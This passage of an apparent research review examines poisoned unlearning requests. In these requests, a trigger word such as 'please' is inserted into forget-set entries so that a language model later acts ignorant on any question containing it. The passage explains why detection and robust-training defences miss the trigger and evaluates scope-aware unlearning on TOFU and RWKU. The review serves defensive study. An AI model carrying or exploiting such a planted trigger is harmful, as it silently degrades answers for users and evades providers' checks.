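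A proof for a simplified linear classifier shows why the changes can be so small. The classifier is the sum of its training examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$, and unlearning subtracts the submitted examples from that sum. If the requester moves each of $m$ examples by a distance $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the classifier shifts by $m\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ training examples in a high-dimensional space, a forget set of the order of $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ examples can make the classifier misclassify everything it was supposed to retain. A requester can therefore make up for smaller changes by submitting more examples. SA depends on a similar accumulation, because a word that does no harm in one question does a good deal of harm when it appears in 130.

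Huang and colleagues then tested six ways of checking a submitted image against the provider's records. A provider without room for all its training images could store short fingerprints of them. Four of the checks use image hashes, which reduce a picture to a string of bits that changes little when the picture changes little:

- Average hashing shrinks the image to a coarse grid and records which cells are brighter than the mean.
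- Difference hashing records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour.
- Perceptual hashing and wavelet hashing summarise the image's coarse structure with two different mathematical transforms.

The fifth check, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images produce inside a trained image network, which tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. The sixth requires the full training set and measures the distance between raw pixels. In each case the provider rejects an image if its distance from every stored image exceeds some threshold.

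The threshold can't be zero, because honest people may no longer have the exact file. Re-saving a photograph as a JPEG slightly changes most of its pixels. Huang and colleagues simulated honest requests by re-encoding 100 CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at several quality settings, then tested how well each check separated these copies from the attacker's versions.

They report the answer as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which sums up performance over all possible thresholds. If $d$ is the distance from a submitted image to its nearest stored match, then, leaving ties aside,

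$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(d_{\text{poisoned}} > d_{\text{honest}}\big)$$

for one poisoned and one honest image picked at random. A value of 1 means that every poisoned image lies further out than every honest copy, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. When the attacker could change the pixels without limit, most checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker kept the total change small, at the price of a slightly weaker attack, the score often fell well below 0.5. LPIPS was highly effective against the unlimited attack and the weakest of the checks against the limited one.

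An AUROC below 0.5 means the poisoned images were usually closer to the stored originals than the honest copies were. At 0.3, for example, the honest copy is farther from the original in 70 per cent of pairs, so a threshold strict enough to stop most of the poison would reject even more of the honest requests. Reversing the detector's verdicts would not help here, although it can in other settings. The reversed rule would reject perfect copies, and an attacker could pass it by making larger changes. Distance measures how much an image has changed, but the harm depends on the direction of the change. JPEG compression alters many pixels in ways that matter little to the classifier.

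Membership checks still have some use. The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 when it started from images unrelated to the training set. Ten images that began as random pixels cut accuracy on the retained data by 67 percentage points. Huang and colleagues expect the checks to catch most such attempts, because those images resemble nothing in the provider's records. A membership check therefore forces the attacker to obtain real training data and stay close to it, which is not very hard for someone whose own data were used to train the model.

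### The same check on text

Honest requests tend to differ more from the training data for text than for images. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) observes that a person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song or a book may not know which passages, quotations or near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus are responsible. The text they submit may not match anything in the corpus word for word.

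Such requests can still work. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, ran NPO and representation misdirection (RMU) on forget sets with incomplete, rewritten or watermarked text. Both methods still worked well as long as the text kept its core meaning. A provider that insisted on exact matches would therefore reject requests it could have honoured. Wang and colleagues infer that unlearning depends more on the meaning of the text than on its exact wording. This is compatible with an attack that works through the word "please", because SA leaves the removal of the target intact and does its damage elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did not test malicious alterations.

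A tolerant check must accept paraphrases, and a paraphrase changes more words than SA does. Suppose the training data contain the question "In which genre does Carmen Montenegro mainly write?" The distance below is the fewest words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Submitted question | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| In which genre does Carmen Montenegro mainly write, please? | 1 |
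| What kind of books is Carmen Montenegro known for? | 7 |

Ren and colleagues' insertion rates imply that the added words make up about one token in 15 of a rewritten entry on TOFU, and one in 30 on RWKU. Repeating Huang and colleagues' experiment on text, with honest paraphrases in place of JPEG copies, would probably again give an AUROC below 0.5 for a word-matching check. A check based on meaning would have the same difficulty, since adding "please" to a question hardly changes its meaning.

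These checks also require the original corpus, which a provider that fine-tunes someone else's open model may not have. The alternative is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether it trained on a passage. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) describes the usual detectors as testing whether the model's average loss on the passage is suspiciously low. That average loss is again the score $s(x)$, so the simplest loss-based membership test keeps and rejects the same passages as high-loss removal, and SA should pass both for the same reason.

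The test is also unreliable on unpoisoned data. *Confess What You Know* cites earlier work in which membership inference did little better than chance on language models' pre-training data. A model may train on a given document only once among trillions of tokens, and predictable prose has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Results on TOFU would make the test look more reliable than it is, because models fine-tuned on TOFU can recite the answers.

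*Confess What You Know* tests whether the model reproduces a fact, rather than where the fact came from. It prompts the model with the same question several times and keeps the fact if the answers do not contradict one another too much. The paper applies this check to facts drawn from the model itself, but a provider could also apply it to a submitted list. The check would remove facts the model never learned, but would pass the poisoned TOFU entries because the model has learned every fact in them.

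Li and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditing the forget set alone may not rule out a stealthy attack. They propose that the requester submit only a name or short description.

### What wrong decisions cost

*Confess What You Know* measured how much harm an honest request does when it includes facts the model never learned. It used gradient ascent to unlearn facts about 20 fictional authors from TOFU. One request covered five facts per author that the model had learned, and the other added five per author that it had never seen. After 60 steps, the model had forgotten the learned facts about equally well in both runs, with average probabilities of 0.312 and 0.292 for the original answers. But the probability of correct answers about other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.658 after the smaller request and to 0.412 after the larger one. ROUGE-L differed much less (0.640 against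 0.609), so the extra harm was mostly a loss of confidence in the right answer, which did not always change the wording of the reply.

The paper explains the damage with a first-order estimate. If $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, $g_{\text{ret}}$ the gradient on the knowledge to keep, and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step of gradient ascent changes the loss on the kept knowledge by about

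$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} \approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\, g_{\text{ret}}\rangle.$$

For facts the model had never learned, this overlap was far larger than for facts it had.

A provider could compute the overlap before making any update and reject requests for which it is high. The paper uses the overlap only to diagnose damage, but as a filter it would estimate harm directly, unlike loss and distance. It should catch requests that damage the model broadly. It would probably miss SA, which leaves clean utility intact, because the overlap would look normal on ordinary questions and rise only on questions containing "please". The provider would already have to know which word to test for the filter to detect the attack.

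High-loss removal can also harm honest requesters, because it drops some of their entries without telling them, and the model may keep what those entries described. In the *Confess What You Know* experiment, each author also had five learned facts that nobody asked to remove, and forgetting did not spread to them from the requested facts. After the smaller request, the average probability of the answers about those five facts was 0.624, close to the 0.658 for unrelated authors and twice the 0.312 for the requested facts. Forgetting apparently did spread in the GD runs of Ren and colleagues, since the forgotten authors still scored below 0.01 after a third of the entries had been removed. The harm to an honest requester therefore depends on the unlearning method. *FIT to Forget* describes the same trade-off in its search for redundant text, where aggressive pruning can leave content in the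 model that a person had a right to remove.

The balance also depends on how common poisoned requests are, which nobody knows. Suppose one request in a thousand is poisoned, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would catch 9 poisoned ones and flag about 500 honest ones. If flagged requests go to a human reviewer, the provider can perhaps handle that number, although a reviewer who reads SA's entries one at a time will find only polite questions. If the provider refuses flagged requests, it turns away about 55 honest people for every attacker it stops, and privacy law may entitle many of those people to the deletion.

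## Why do robust training and later clean-up not repair the damage?

A provider that cannot identify the poisoned entries can still try to limit their effect by using a training method that tolerates some bad data, or by repairing the model after the update. Robust training works against some kinds of ordinary poisoning because it reduces the influence of examples that are unusual or few. With an unlearning request, however, the provider has to act on the submitted examples, and reducing their influence also reduces the forgetting.

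Neither Ren and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested trimming, gradient clipping or voting during training on a poisoned request, and no test by another group is known. These methods' effect in unlearning is therefore inferred from how they work.

### Trimming the highest losses

Trimming applies the high-loss filter again and again during training. In the algorithm of *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018), each round selects the fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples with the smallest current loss,

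$$S_t = \arg\min_{|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S} f_{\theta_t}(s_i),$$

and updates the model on those examples alone. As the model gets better at the clean examples, the poisoned ones should stand out more. A version for regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) requires most of the training data to be clean, a condition that a requester who writes the whole forget set can break.

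GD reverses the sign of the loss, so a provider that trims high-loss entries has to decide which loss to rank by. If it ranks by the forget loss, $\log p$, it drops the entries the model remembers best, which most need unlearning. If it ranks by the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, it drops each entry once the model has forgotten it and brings it back once the others are equally forgotten. Both rankings measure how far forgetting has gone, which has little to do with whether a question contains "please". IDK minimises its loss in the normal direction, but trimming would drop whichever questions the model is slowest to learn to refuse.

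The provider also has to guess how much to trim. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) poisoned three real datasets at a rate of 4 per cent and trimmed them using various estimates of that rate. Test error rose when the estimate was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because trimming removed so many good examples that the model learned a different distribution. In unlearning, trimming too much may also leave the dropped material in the model. Ren and colleagues gave their one-off filter the correct share, which a real provider would not know.

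### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples during training. The poisoned ones were larger and pointed in a different direction. Their proposed defence is to limit both differences, and they tried it with an existing privacy technique, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the update uses

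$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

The limit $C$ caps the length of each example's gradient, and the second term adds random noise of strength $\sigma$. On small models, training this way halved the accuracy lost to randomly flipped labels. It also stopped an attack that used a single poisoned example, and another attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed. It did little against one strong attack that Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

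In unlearning, a low cap on gradient size would slow the removal of honest entries, because their gradients grow as the model forgets them. For one token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own score (the number the model converts into a probability) is $1-p$. In ordinary training, $p$ rises as the model learns the example, so the gradient shrinks. Under gradient ascent, $p$ falls, and the derivative grows from 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 to 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01.

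A cap on gradient size could still help by keeping GD's forget loss from overwhelming the retain loss late in training and by limiting the large gradients from facts the model barely knows. It would probably do little against the Stealthy Attack (SA), because no single entry needs a large gradient. Random noise tends to cancel out over many steps, but the gradients of SA's entries share a component that ties "please" to acting ignorant. If the provider cuts the gradients of 130 entries to the same length, that component still adds up 130 times.

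The NPO results suggest that limiting the influence of single examples is not enough. NPO already shrinks each example's gradient as the model unlearns it, yet the lowest trigger utility after SA was under NPO, on Mistral. This evidence is indirect because NPO's weighting isn't the same as clipping.

### Training on partitions and voting

Voting has the strongest guarantee of these methods. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) assigns each training example to one of many partitions, trains a separate classifier on each partition, and takes the majority's answer. One poisoned example can then corrupt only one voter. If the leading answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, an attacker who changes $k$ examples cannot alter the result as long as

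$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2k+1,$$

because each change can at worst move one vote from the leader to the runner-up. The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. For at least half of the test images, it covered more than 500 inserted or deleted training images in one task and 20 in another. As the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, such methods assume that the poisoned examples are few compared with the whole training set.

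*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended voting to language models, where a change in one token affects every token after it. The method can also certify that an attacker who changes a given number of examples cannot make the model produce a particular harmful phrase. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. However, running the model takes much more compute, because every voter has to process the prompt. The guarantees were also much weaker for preference-based training, which NPO adapts, than for ordinary fine-tuning.

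For agents that call software tools, Ghitu and Wicker could certify answers when an attacker changed up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset. That would be two entries in a forget set of 400, but SA rewrites about 130.

Voting also works against forgetting, so adding more voters would not solve the problem. Suppose a provider makes 20 copies of a model and has each copy unlearn a different author. Nineteen copies can still answer questions about any given author, so the majority vote returns the answer that the provider promised to remove. To prevent this, most copies would have to unlearn each author. But then a requester who has put "please" in the entries for every author would affect every copy.

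A provider that had used partitions from the start could also honour a request by deleting the data and retraining only the partitions that contained them. The requester's wording would then never enter a forget loss. A provider with a single finished model cannot use this method.

### The retain loss

GD, NPO and IDK already include one safeguard, the retain loss, but SA worked against all three. The retain loss did protect the prompts it covered. After a poisoned GD request to forget 10 per cent of TOFU, LLaMA scored 0.524 on questions about the remaining invented authors, slightly more than after an unpoisoned request. With "please" added to the same questions, it scored 0.187. These authors were in the retain set, so the model was trained on the answers throughout the update, but apparently not often enough with questions that contained "please".

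Raising the weight $\lambda$ would increase the influence of the prompts already in the retain set, but it would not add any that contain the requester's word. Even if the provider matched the retain set's word frequencies to those of the request, the requester could switch to phrases or sentence patterns, which are harder to match.

Huang and colleagues tested two such safeguards against their altered images: an ordinary retain loss, and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the updated model's output probabilities on the retained images have moved from the original model's. For each forget-set size, the table gives the largest fall in accuracy on the retained images among five forget sets, in percentage points.

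| Images in forget set | CIFAR-10, no safeguard | CIFAR-10, retain loss | CIFAR-10, KL penalty | ImageNet, no safeguard | ImageNet, retain loss | ImageNet, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 50 | 94.4 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| 100 | 95.5 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

Even with a safeguard, the largest falls ranged from about 89 to 97 points. The missing-word explanation does not apply here, because Huang and colleagues measured the damage on the retained images.

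However, the safeguards could have almost no effect. Huang and colleagues processed images in batches of 128 and went through the forget set once, so unlearning up to 100 images took a single update. Before that update, the model being unlearned is identical to the original, so the KL divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The gradient of the retain loss is also small, because the original model already classifies the retained images well. The three methods therefore make nearly the same update, which may be why an attack designed for one of them worked about equally well on the others, with falls of 91 to 94 points for sets of 20 images.

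These figures show that a retain term does not protect a model from one badly chosen step, but they are weak evidence about a retain loss that acts over many steps, as it did during the ten passes Ren and colleagues made through their data. Any routine test would also reveal a 90-point fall, and the provider could then discard the update, whereas SA leaves ordinary scores intact.

### Fine-tuning on clean data afterwards

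Clean-up relies on the fact that neural networks tend to lose old associations as they learn new material. Ren and colleagues first applied the poisoned request, then trained the models further on a separate set of invented books and authors. They hoped this would weaken the link between "please" and acting ignorant.

On average, trigger utility rose from 0.180 to 0.537 on LLaMA and from 0.087 to 0.213 on Mistral. But recall of the forgotten data, measured by ROUGE-L on questions about the forgotten authors, also rose, from below 0.1 on both models to 0.343 on LLaMA and 0.304 on Mistral. The results varied widely between unlearning methods.

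| Model and method | Trigger utility before clean-up | Trigger utility after | Score on forgotten authors before | Score on forgotten authors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 0.160 | 0.658 | 0.008 | 0.358 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.217 | 0.221 | 0.225 | 0.310 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 0.164 | 0.731 | 0.029 | 0.362 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.056 | 0.192 | 0.002 | 0.323 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.368 |
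| Mistral, IDK | 0.192 | 0.444 | 0.027 | 0.220 |

Under IDK, clean-up raised trigger utility above its level after an honest request (0.496 on LLaMA and 0.437 on Mistral). Under GD, trigger utility nearly reached the corresponding level on LLaMA (0.658 against 0.683) but fell far short on Mistral. Under NPO, clean-up did not repair the damage on either model, although the score on the forgotten authors rose on both. On Mistral, the provider would end up with a model that still fails on "please" and has also regained some of the knowledge it was meant to forget.

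Ren and colleagues do not explain why NPO differs. It may be because clean-up has the same gap as the retain loss. If few of the new questions contain "please", the training does little to correct the model's response to that word, while questions about the forgotten authors closely resemble the new questions. This would fit the NPO rows but would not explain the recovery under GD and IDK.

The higher scores on forgotten authors do not alone establish that the intended unlearning was lost, although Ren and colleagues interpret them that way. After clean-up, all six scores were between 0.220 and 0.368, and a Llama-2-7B model that had never seen TOFU's authors scored 0.364. Training on more invented authors may have taught the models to give fluent answers again without restoring the facts. This comparison is rough because the base models differ. A test based on the probabilities of true and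 false answers would have been more informative.

### Why clean training can restore what was forgotten

Research on *relearning*, the recovery of removed knowledge through further fine-tuning, gives better evidence of the conflict because it mostly uses multiple-choice tests, where fluency without knowledge does not raise the score. Shankar and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU). They also describe a method that returns accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 before unlearning, by changing only the model's activations. Because the parameters did not change, they must still have contained the knowledge.

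If unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge, repairing the damage conflicts with keeping that knowledge forgotten. After a poisoned request, a question about a forgotten author and an ordinary question containing "please" may both trigger the same suppression. Training on ordinary answers weakens the suppression in general, but the provider wants to weaken it only for "please".

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, measured how quickly the suppression fails. They used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model for one pass on a few examples from the forget set. They also tried a defence called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). The table shows accuracy on the biology questions. Lower accuracy means better forgetting, and guessing would score about 25 per cent.

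| Unlearning method | No relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |

Relearning on 60 examples from the forget set undid nearly all of NPO's effect. A provider's clean-up data would not contain the forget set, so these figures probably overstate the risk. When Fan and colleagues instead used 60 news articles, maths problems or film reviews, the model unlearned with SAM again retained more of its unlearning than the one unlearned with plain NPO.

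Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the directions in which a model's internal representations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between texts, and they reflect features that many texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changes these directions and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of the change. In a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share recovered along direction $k$ as

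$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same extent. The derivation assumes that the relearning data share their dominant directions with the forget set. Clean-up data about other invented authors might well do so, given how similar the questions are.

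### Would lasting unlearning make clean-up usable?

If the removal of the target could survive further training, a provider might be able to wash out the trigger and keep the forgetting. Two groups have made unlearning more durable. Fan and colleagues do it by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\leq\rho}\ L_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta).$$

At each step, SAM searches for the small change $\delta$ in the parameters that would do most to undo the forgetting, then trains the model to keep forgetting after that change. The radius $\rho$, which limits the size of $\delta$, has to suit the task. At 0.001 the method gave little protection, and at 0.1 it interfered with unlearning. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, SAM's gains were inconsistent, and it often somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

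Xiao and colleagues instead remove the dominant directions from the representations before computing the forget loss, so that unlearning acts on directions that are harder to recover. They unlearned a whole forget set, retrained the model on 80 per cent of it, and tested the model on the other 20 per cent. On computer-security questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6 per cent. RMU reduced accuracy to 28.7 per cent, but relearning raised it to 54.6 per cent. Adding their method to RMU hardly helped, as accuracy still returned to 53.9 per cent. Their best combination changed the underlying loss and also filtered dominant directions out of the gradients. With it, accuracy was 25.9 per cent after unlearning and only 31.6 per cent after relearning.

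Either method could also make the poison last longer. SAM's forget loss includes the poisoned entries, so the model would also learn to keep acting ignorant after "please" under the same changes to its parameters. One polite word probably accounts for little of the variation between texts, so its effect may lie in the minor directions. If it does, the method of Xiao and colleagues would strengthen the effect there, where clean-up has the most difficulty reaching it. Xiao and colleagues warn that persistent unlearning could be used to suppress beneficial knowledge or remove safety behaviour.

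Neither group reports a test on a poisoned request, and Ren and colleagues did not combine clean-up with durable unlearning. *FIT to Forget* includes both malicious requests and relearning in its threat model, but its malicious user does harm by sending many requests in quick succession, not by altering their text. The question therefore seems open. An experiment could apply the same poisoned request with plain NPO and with NPO plus SAM, fine-tune both models on clean data, and compare trigger utility and forgetting at each stage. Plain NPO may be a difficult baseline, since on Mistral its trigger survived clean-up even without SAM.

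## How does scope-aware unlearning work, and how much does it recover?

Scope-aware Unlearning (SU), the defence that Ren and colleagues propose, works during the unlearning update, whereas clean-up tries to break the link between "please" and acting ignorant after the update has formed it. The forget and retain losses leave out ordinary questions that appear alongside an unlearning signal, so SU adds that case.

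### The objective and one training batch

Let $L_u$ be the original objective, which is GD, NPO or IDK together with its retain loss. SU minimises

$$L_u + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\;x_f\in D_f}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_f \oplus x)\big].$$

Here $x_f$ is a prompt from the forget set, $x$ is a prompt from the retain set, and $y$ is the normal answer to $x$. The symbol $\oplus$ joins the two prompts end to end, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the new term. Ren and colleagues call the joined prompts scope samples and build them from prompts already in each training batch, so the provider needs no extra data.

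Suppose a batch under GD contains two entries. One comes from a poisoned forget set and asks about Carmen Montenegro's genre, with "please" at the end. The other comes from the retain set and asks about another invented author, called Ana Reis for this example, who was born in Porto. The training step computes three losses:

| Loss | Prompt | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | In which genre does Carmen Montenegro mainly write, please? | "Historical Fiction" becomes less likely |
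| Retain | Where was Ana Reis born? | "Porto" becomes more likely |
| Scope | In which genre does Carmen Montenegro mainly write, please? Where was Ana Reis born? | "Porto" becomes more likely |

The scope loss is computed only on the answer about Ana Reis. Its prompt contains both Montenegro's name and "please", which the forget loss is turning into signals to act ignorant, so the model can lower the scope loss only by answering despite them. To do well on all three losses, it has to act ignorant about Montenegro's genre but not about the rest of the prompt.

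Ren and colleagues describe the method as lightweight but give no training times. The scope loss needs its own pass through the model, on a longer prompt than the other two losses use, so each training step probably takes at least 50% longer.

### Why the provider need not find the trigger

SU keeps every word in the forget loss and tries to limit each word's effect. Ren and colleagues rejected the more obvious repair of leaving ordinary words out of the loss, partly because it is often unclear which words are ordinary. In their sentence about the imaginary book, "born in 1988" could be classed either way.

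A rough count shows why this can work without knowing the trigger. Suppose a word appears in a share $q$ of the forget prompts and a share $r$ of the retain prompts. Count the training prompts that contain the word, weighted as in the objective. Without SU, the ratio of prompts that call for a normal answer to prompts that call for ignorance is

$$\frac{\lambda r}{q}.$$

The Stealthy Attack (SA) makes $q$ large for a word whose $r$ is small, which pushes this ratio towards zero. With SU, the ratio is at least

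$$\frac{\lambda r}{q} + \eta,$$

because the scope samples draw their first half from the same forget set. A requester who puts "please" into more entries also puts it into more scope samples. The same holds for a phrase, or for a word that nobody at the provider has thought of, provided it appears in the forget prompts. The count is only a guide, since the effect of each example also depends on how badly the model is doing on it.

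### Results on TOFU

The table shows trigger utility for requests to forget 10 per cent of TOFU, averaged over five seeds. The share recovered is the gain from SU divided by the loss from the attack, so 100 per cent means trigger utility is as high as it is after an honest request. The last column shows the standard deviation across seeds with SU.

| Model and method | $\eta$ | Honest request | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, SU | Share recovered | Spread with SU |
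|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 12 | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 | 100% | 0.129 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 5 | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 | 100% | 0.015 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 5 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 | 130% | 0.025 |
| Mistral, GD | 5 | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 | 46% | 0.052 |
| Mistral, NPO | 5 | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 | 34% | 0.132 |
| Mistral, IDK | 5 | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 | 74% | 0.020 |

On LLaMA, scope-aware unlearning (SU) recovered all the performance lost to the attack. On Mistral, it recovered between a third and three quarters of the lost performance, and under GD and NPO the model still failed on most questions containing "please".

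With smaller requests, SU no longer recovered all the lost utility on LLaMA. When the request covered 5 per cent of TOFU, SU raised LLaMA's average trigger utility from 0.381 to 0.613, compared with 0.684 after an honest request, recovering about 76 per cent of the loss. On Mistral, it raised the average from 0.206 to 0.359, compared with 0.494 after an honest request, recovering about 53 per cent.

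A recovery of 130 per cent means that the model ended up better off than one that was never poisoned, which a defence against poison alone should not achieve. SU seems to repair some of the considerable damage that even honest unlearning with IDK does. Clean utility on LLaMA was 0.549 after an honest IDK request and 0.689 after a poisoned one with SU. The scope loss also gives the model extra training on the right answers to retained questions, and a lot of it with $\eta$ at 5 or 12. Some of the gain in the other rows may have the same source.

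Ren and colleagues do not report two runs that would separate the effects. The first would measure how much SU helps when the request is not poisoned. The second would leave out the joined prompts and only raise the weight of the retain loss by $\eta$.

SU reduced the standard deviation of trigger utility in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, method and request size. For example, it fell from 0.198 to 0.015 under NPO on LLaMA with the larger request. The exception was NPO on Mistral with the larger request, where it rose from 0.018 to 0.132 around a mean of only 0.198.

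GD on LLaMA also remained fairly unstable. Its trigger utility hardly varied between seeds on the retained invented authors (0.022), but it varied a great deal on real authors (0.176) and world facts (0.200). The scope samples contained only questions about invented authors, so protection may carry over less reliably to subjects that the retain set does not cover.

### The choice of $\eta$ and what SU costs

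Ren and colleagues set $\eta$ to 5 for every TOFU run except GD on LLaMA, where they used 2 for the 5 per cent removal request and presumably 12 for the 10 per cent request. (They list the 12 under "15% removal", but they tested only 5 and 10 per cent.) They do not explain how they chose these values or show results for other values.

A provider can choose $\eta$ by measuring clean utility and forgetting, but can't tell from either whether SU has neutralised the poison. If $\eta$ has to be tuned on trigger utility, the provider must know the trigger, and SU loses its main advantage. The sixfold difference between the two LLaMA settings suggests that one value may not suit every request.

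A large $\eta$ may also weaken forgetting. With $\eta$ at 12, LLaMA's score on the forgotten authors under GD rose from 0.008 without a defence to 0.199 with SU, and the average probability of the original answers rose from practically zero to 0.095. With $\eta$ at 2, on the smaller request, the score was only 0.020. As after clean-up, a score as low as 0.199 does not prove that knowledge of the authors has returned, but the rise does qualify Ren and colleagues' statement that SU preserves unlearning effectiveness. For the larger request, forgetting improved under NPO on Mistral, where the score fell from 0.068 to 0.007, and changed little in the other four combinations.

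On Mistral, SU lowered clean utility, which measures performance on ordinary questions, from 0.584 without a defence to 0.438 under NPO and from 0.515 to 0.455 under IDK, but raised it slightly under GD, from 0.378 to 0.410. Ren and colleagues describe clean utility on TOFU as varying minimally across all settings, which is hard to reconcile with the NPO result.

Measured by the probability Mistral assigns to correct answers, SU recovered 73 per cent of the loss on questions containing "please", compared with 34 per cent by ROUGE-L. The average probability for these questions rose from 0.216 without a defence to 0.472 with NPO and SU, against 0.568 after an honest request. For ordinary questions, the average was 0.575 with NPO and SU, about the same as the 0.569 without a defence. The right answers apparently remain likely under the model, but the replies it writes match them less well. Training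 on two-question prompts with one-question answers may have changed how it begins a reply, though that is a guess. Reading a sample of the replies would quickly show whether it did.

### Results on RWKU and with LoRA

RWKU's forget set is running text, so it has no questions to join. The formula would instead put a passage about the forgotten celebrity before one about the retained celebrity and compute the scope loss on the retained passage. Ren and colleagues used much larger weights for RWKU, 10 for GD and 40 for NPO.

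| Model and method | Trigger utility, honest request | Trigger utility, poisoned, no defence | Trigger utility, poisoned, SU | Clean utility, honest request | Clean utility, poisoned, SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 0.607 | 0.415 | 0.586 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.450 | 0.382 | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.547 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.589 | 0.289 | 0.797 | 0.610 | 0.835 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.536 | 0.392 | 0.506 | 0.583 | 0.618 |

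SU brought trigger utility close to or above its honest level in all four cases, including on Mistral, where SU had done poorly on TOFU. The attack was also weaker here, so there was less utility to recover.

The result for GD on Mistral stands out because SU prevented nearly all the damage from unlearning, most of which occurs even without poison. Before any unlearning, the model scored 0.842 on ordinary questions. An honest request reduced this to 0.610, but a poisoned request with SU left it at 0.835, and the model still scored only 0.022 on the forgotten celebrity. Ren and colleagues suggest that the scope term reinforces correct responses on the retain data. They think this helps more on RWKU because its forget and retain sets differ more, whereas on TOFU the forget loss also suppresses material that closely resembles the retain set.

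Under NPO on Mistral, forgetting got somewhat worse, with the score on the forgotten celebrity rising from 0.064 to 0.151.

With LoRA, SU gave mixed results on requests to forget 10 per cent of TOFU. It raised trigger utility from 0.345 to 0.763 under NPO and from 0.379 to 0.685 under IDK, both slightly above the levels after an honest request. Under GD, it raised trigger utility from 0.093 to 0.458, far below the 0.737 after an honest request. Clean utility under GD also remained lower than after an honest request, at 0.608 against 0.728. Ren and colleagues write that SU restores utility across all metrics with LoRA, but the GD results do not support this.

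### Comparison with high-loss removal and continued fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues compared SU with the two defences they had adapted from work on data poisoning, on the same poisoned requests to forget 10 per cent of TOFU. The figures are averages over GD, NPO and IDK.

| Model and defence | Trigger utility | Share recovered | Clean utility | Score on forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no defence | 0.180 | – | 0.697 | 0.087 |
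| LLaMA, high-loss removal | 0.336 | 34% | 0.676 | 0.124 |
| LLaMA, continued fine-tuning | 0.537 | 78% | 0.776 | 0.343 |
| LLaMA, SU | 0.671 | 107% | 0.734 | 0.161 |
| Mistral, no defence | 0.087 | – | 0.492 | 0.032 |
| Mistral, high-loss removal | 0.181 | 25% | 0.508 | 0.072 |
| Mistral, continued fine-tuning | 0.213 | 33% | 0.553 | 0.304 |
| Mistral, SU | 0.262 | 46% | 0.434 | 0.014 |

SU recovered the most trigger utility on both models, without the rise in scores on the forgotten authors that followed continued fine-tuning. On Mistral, though, its lead was modest, and its clean utility of 0.434 was lower than that of both alternatives. Continued fine-tuning would have been better for most users of that model, but worse for the person who asked for the removal.

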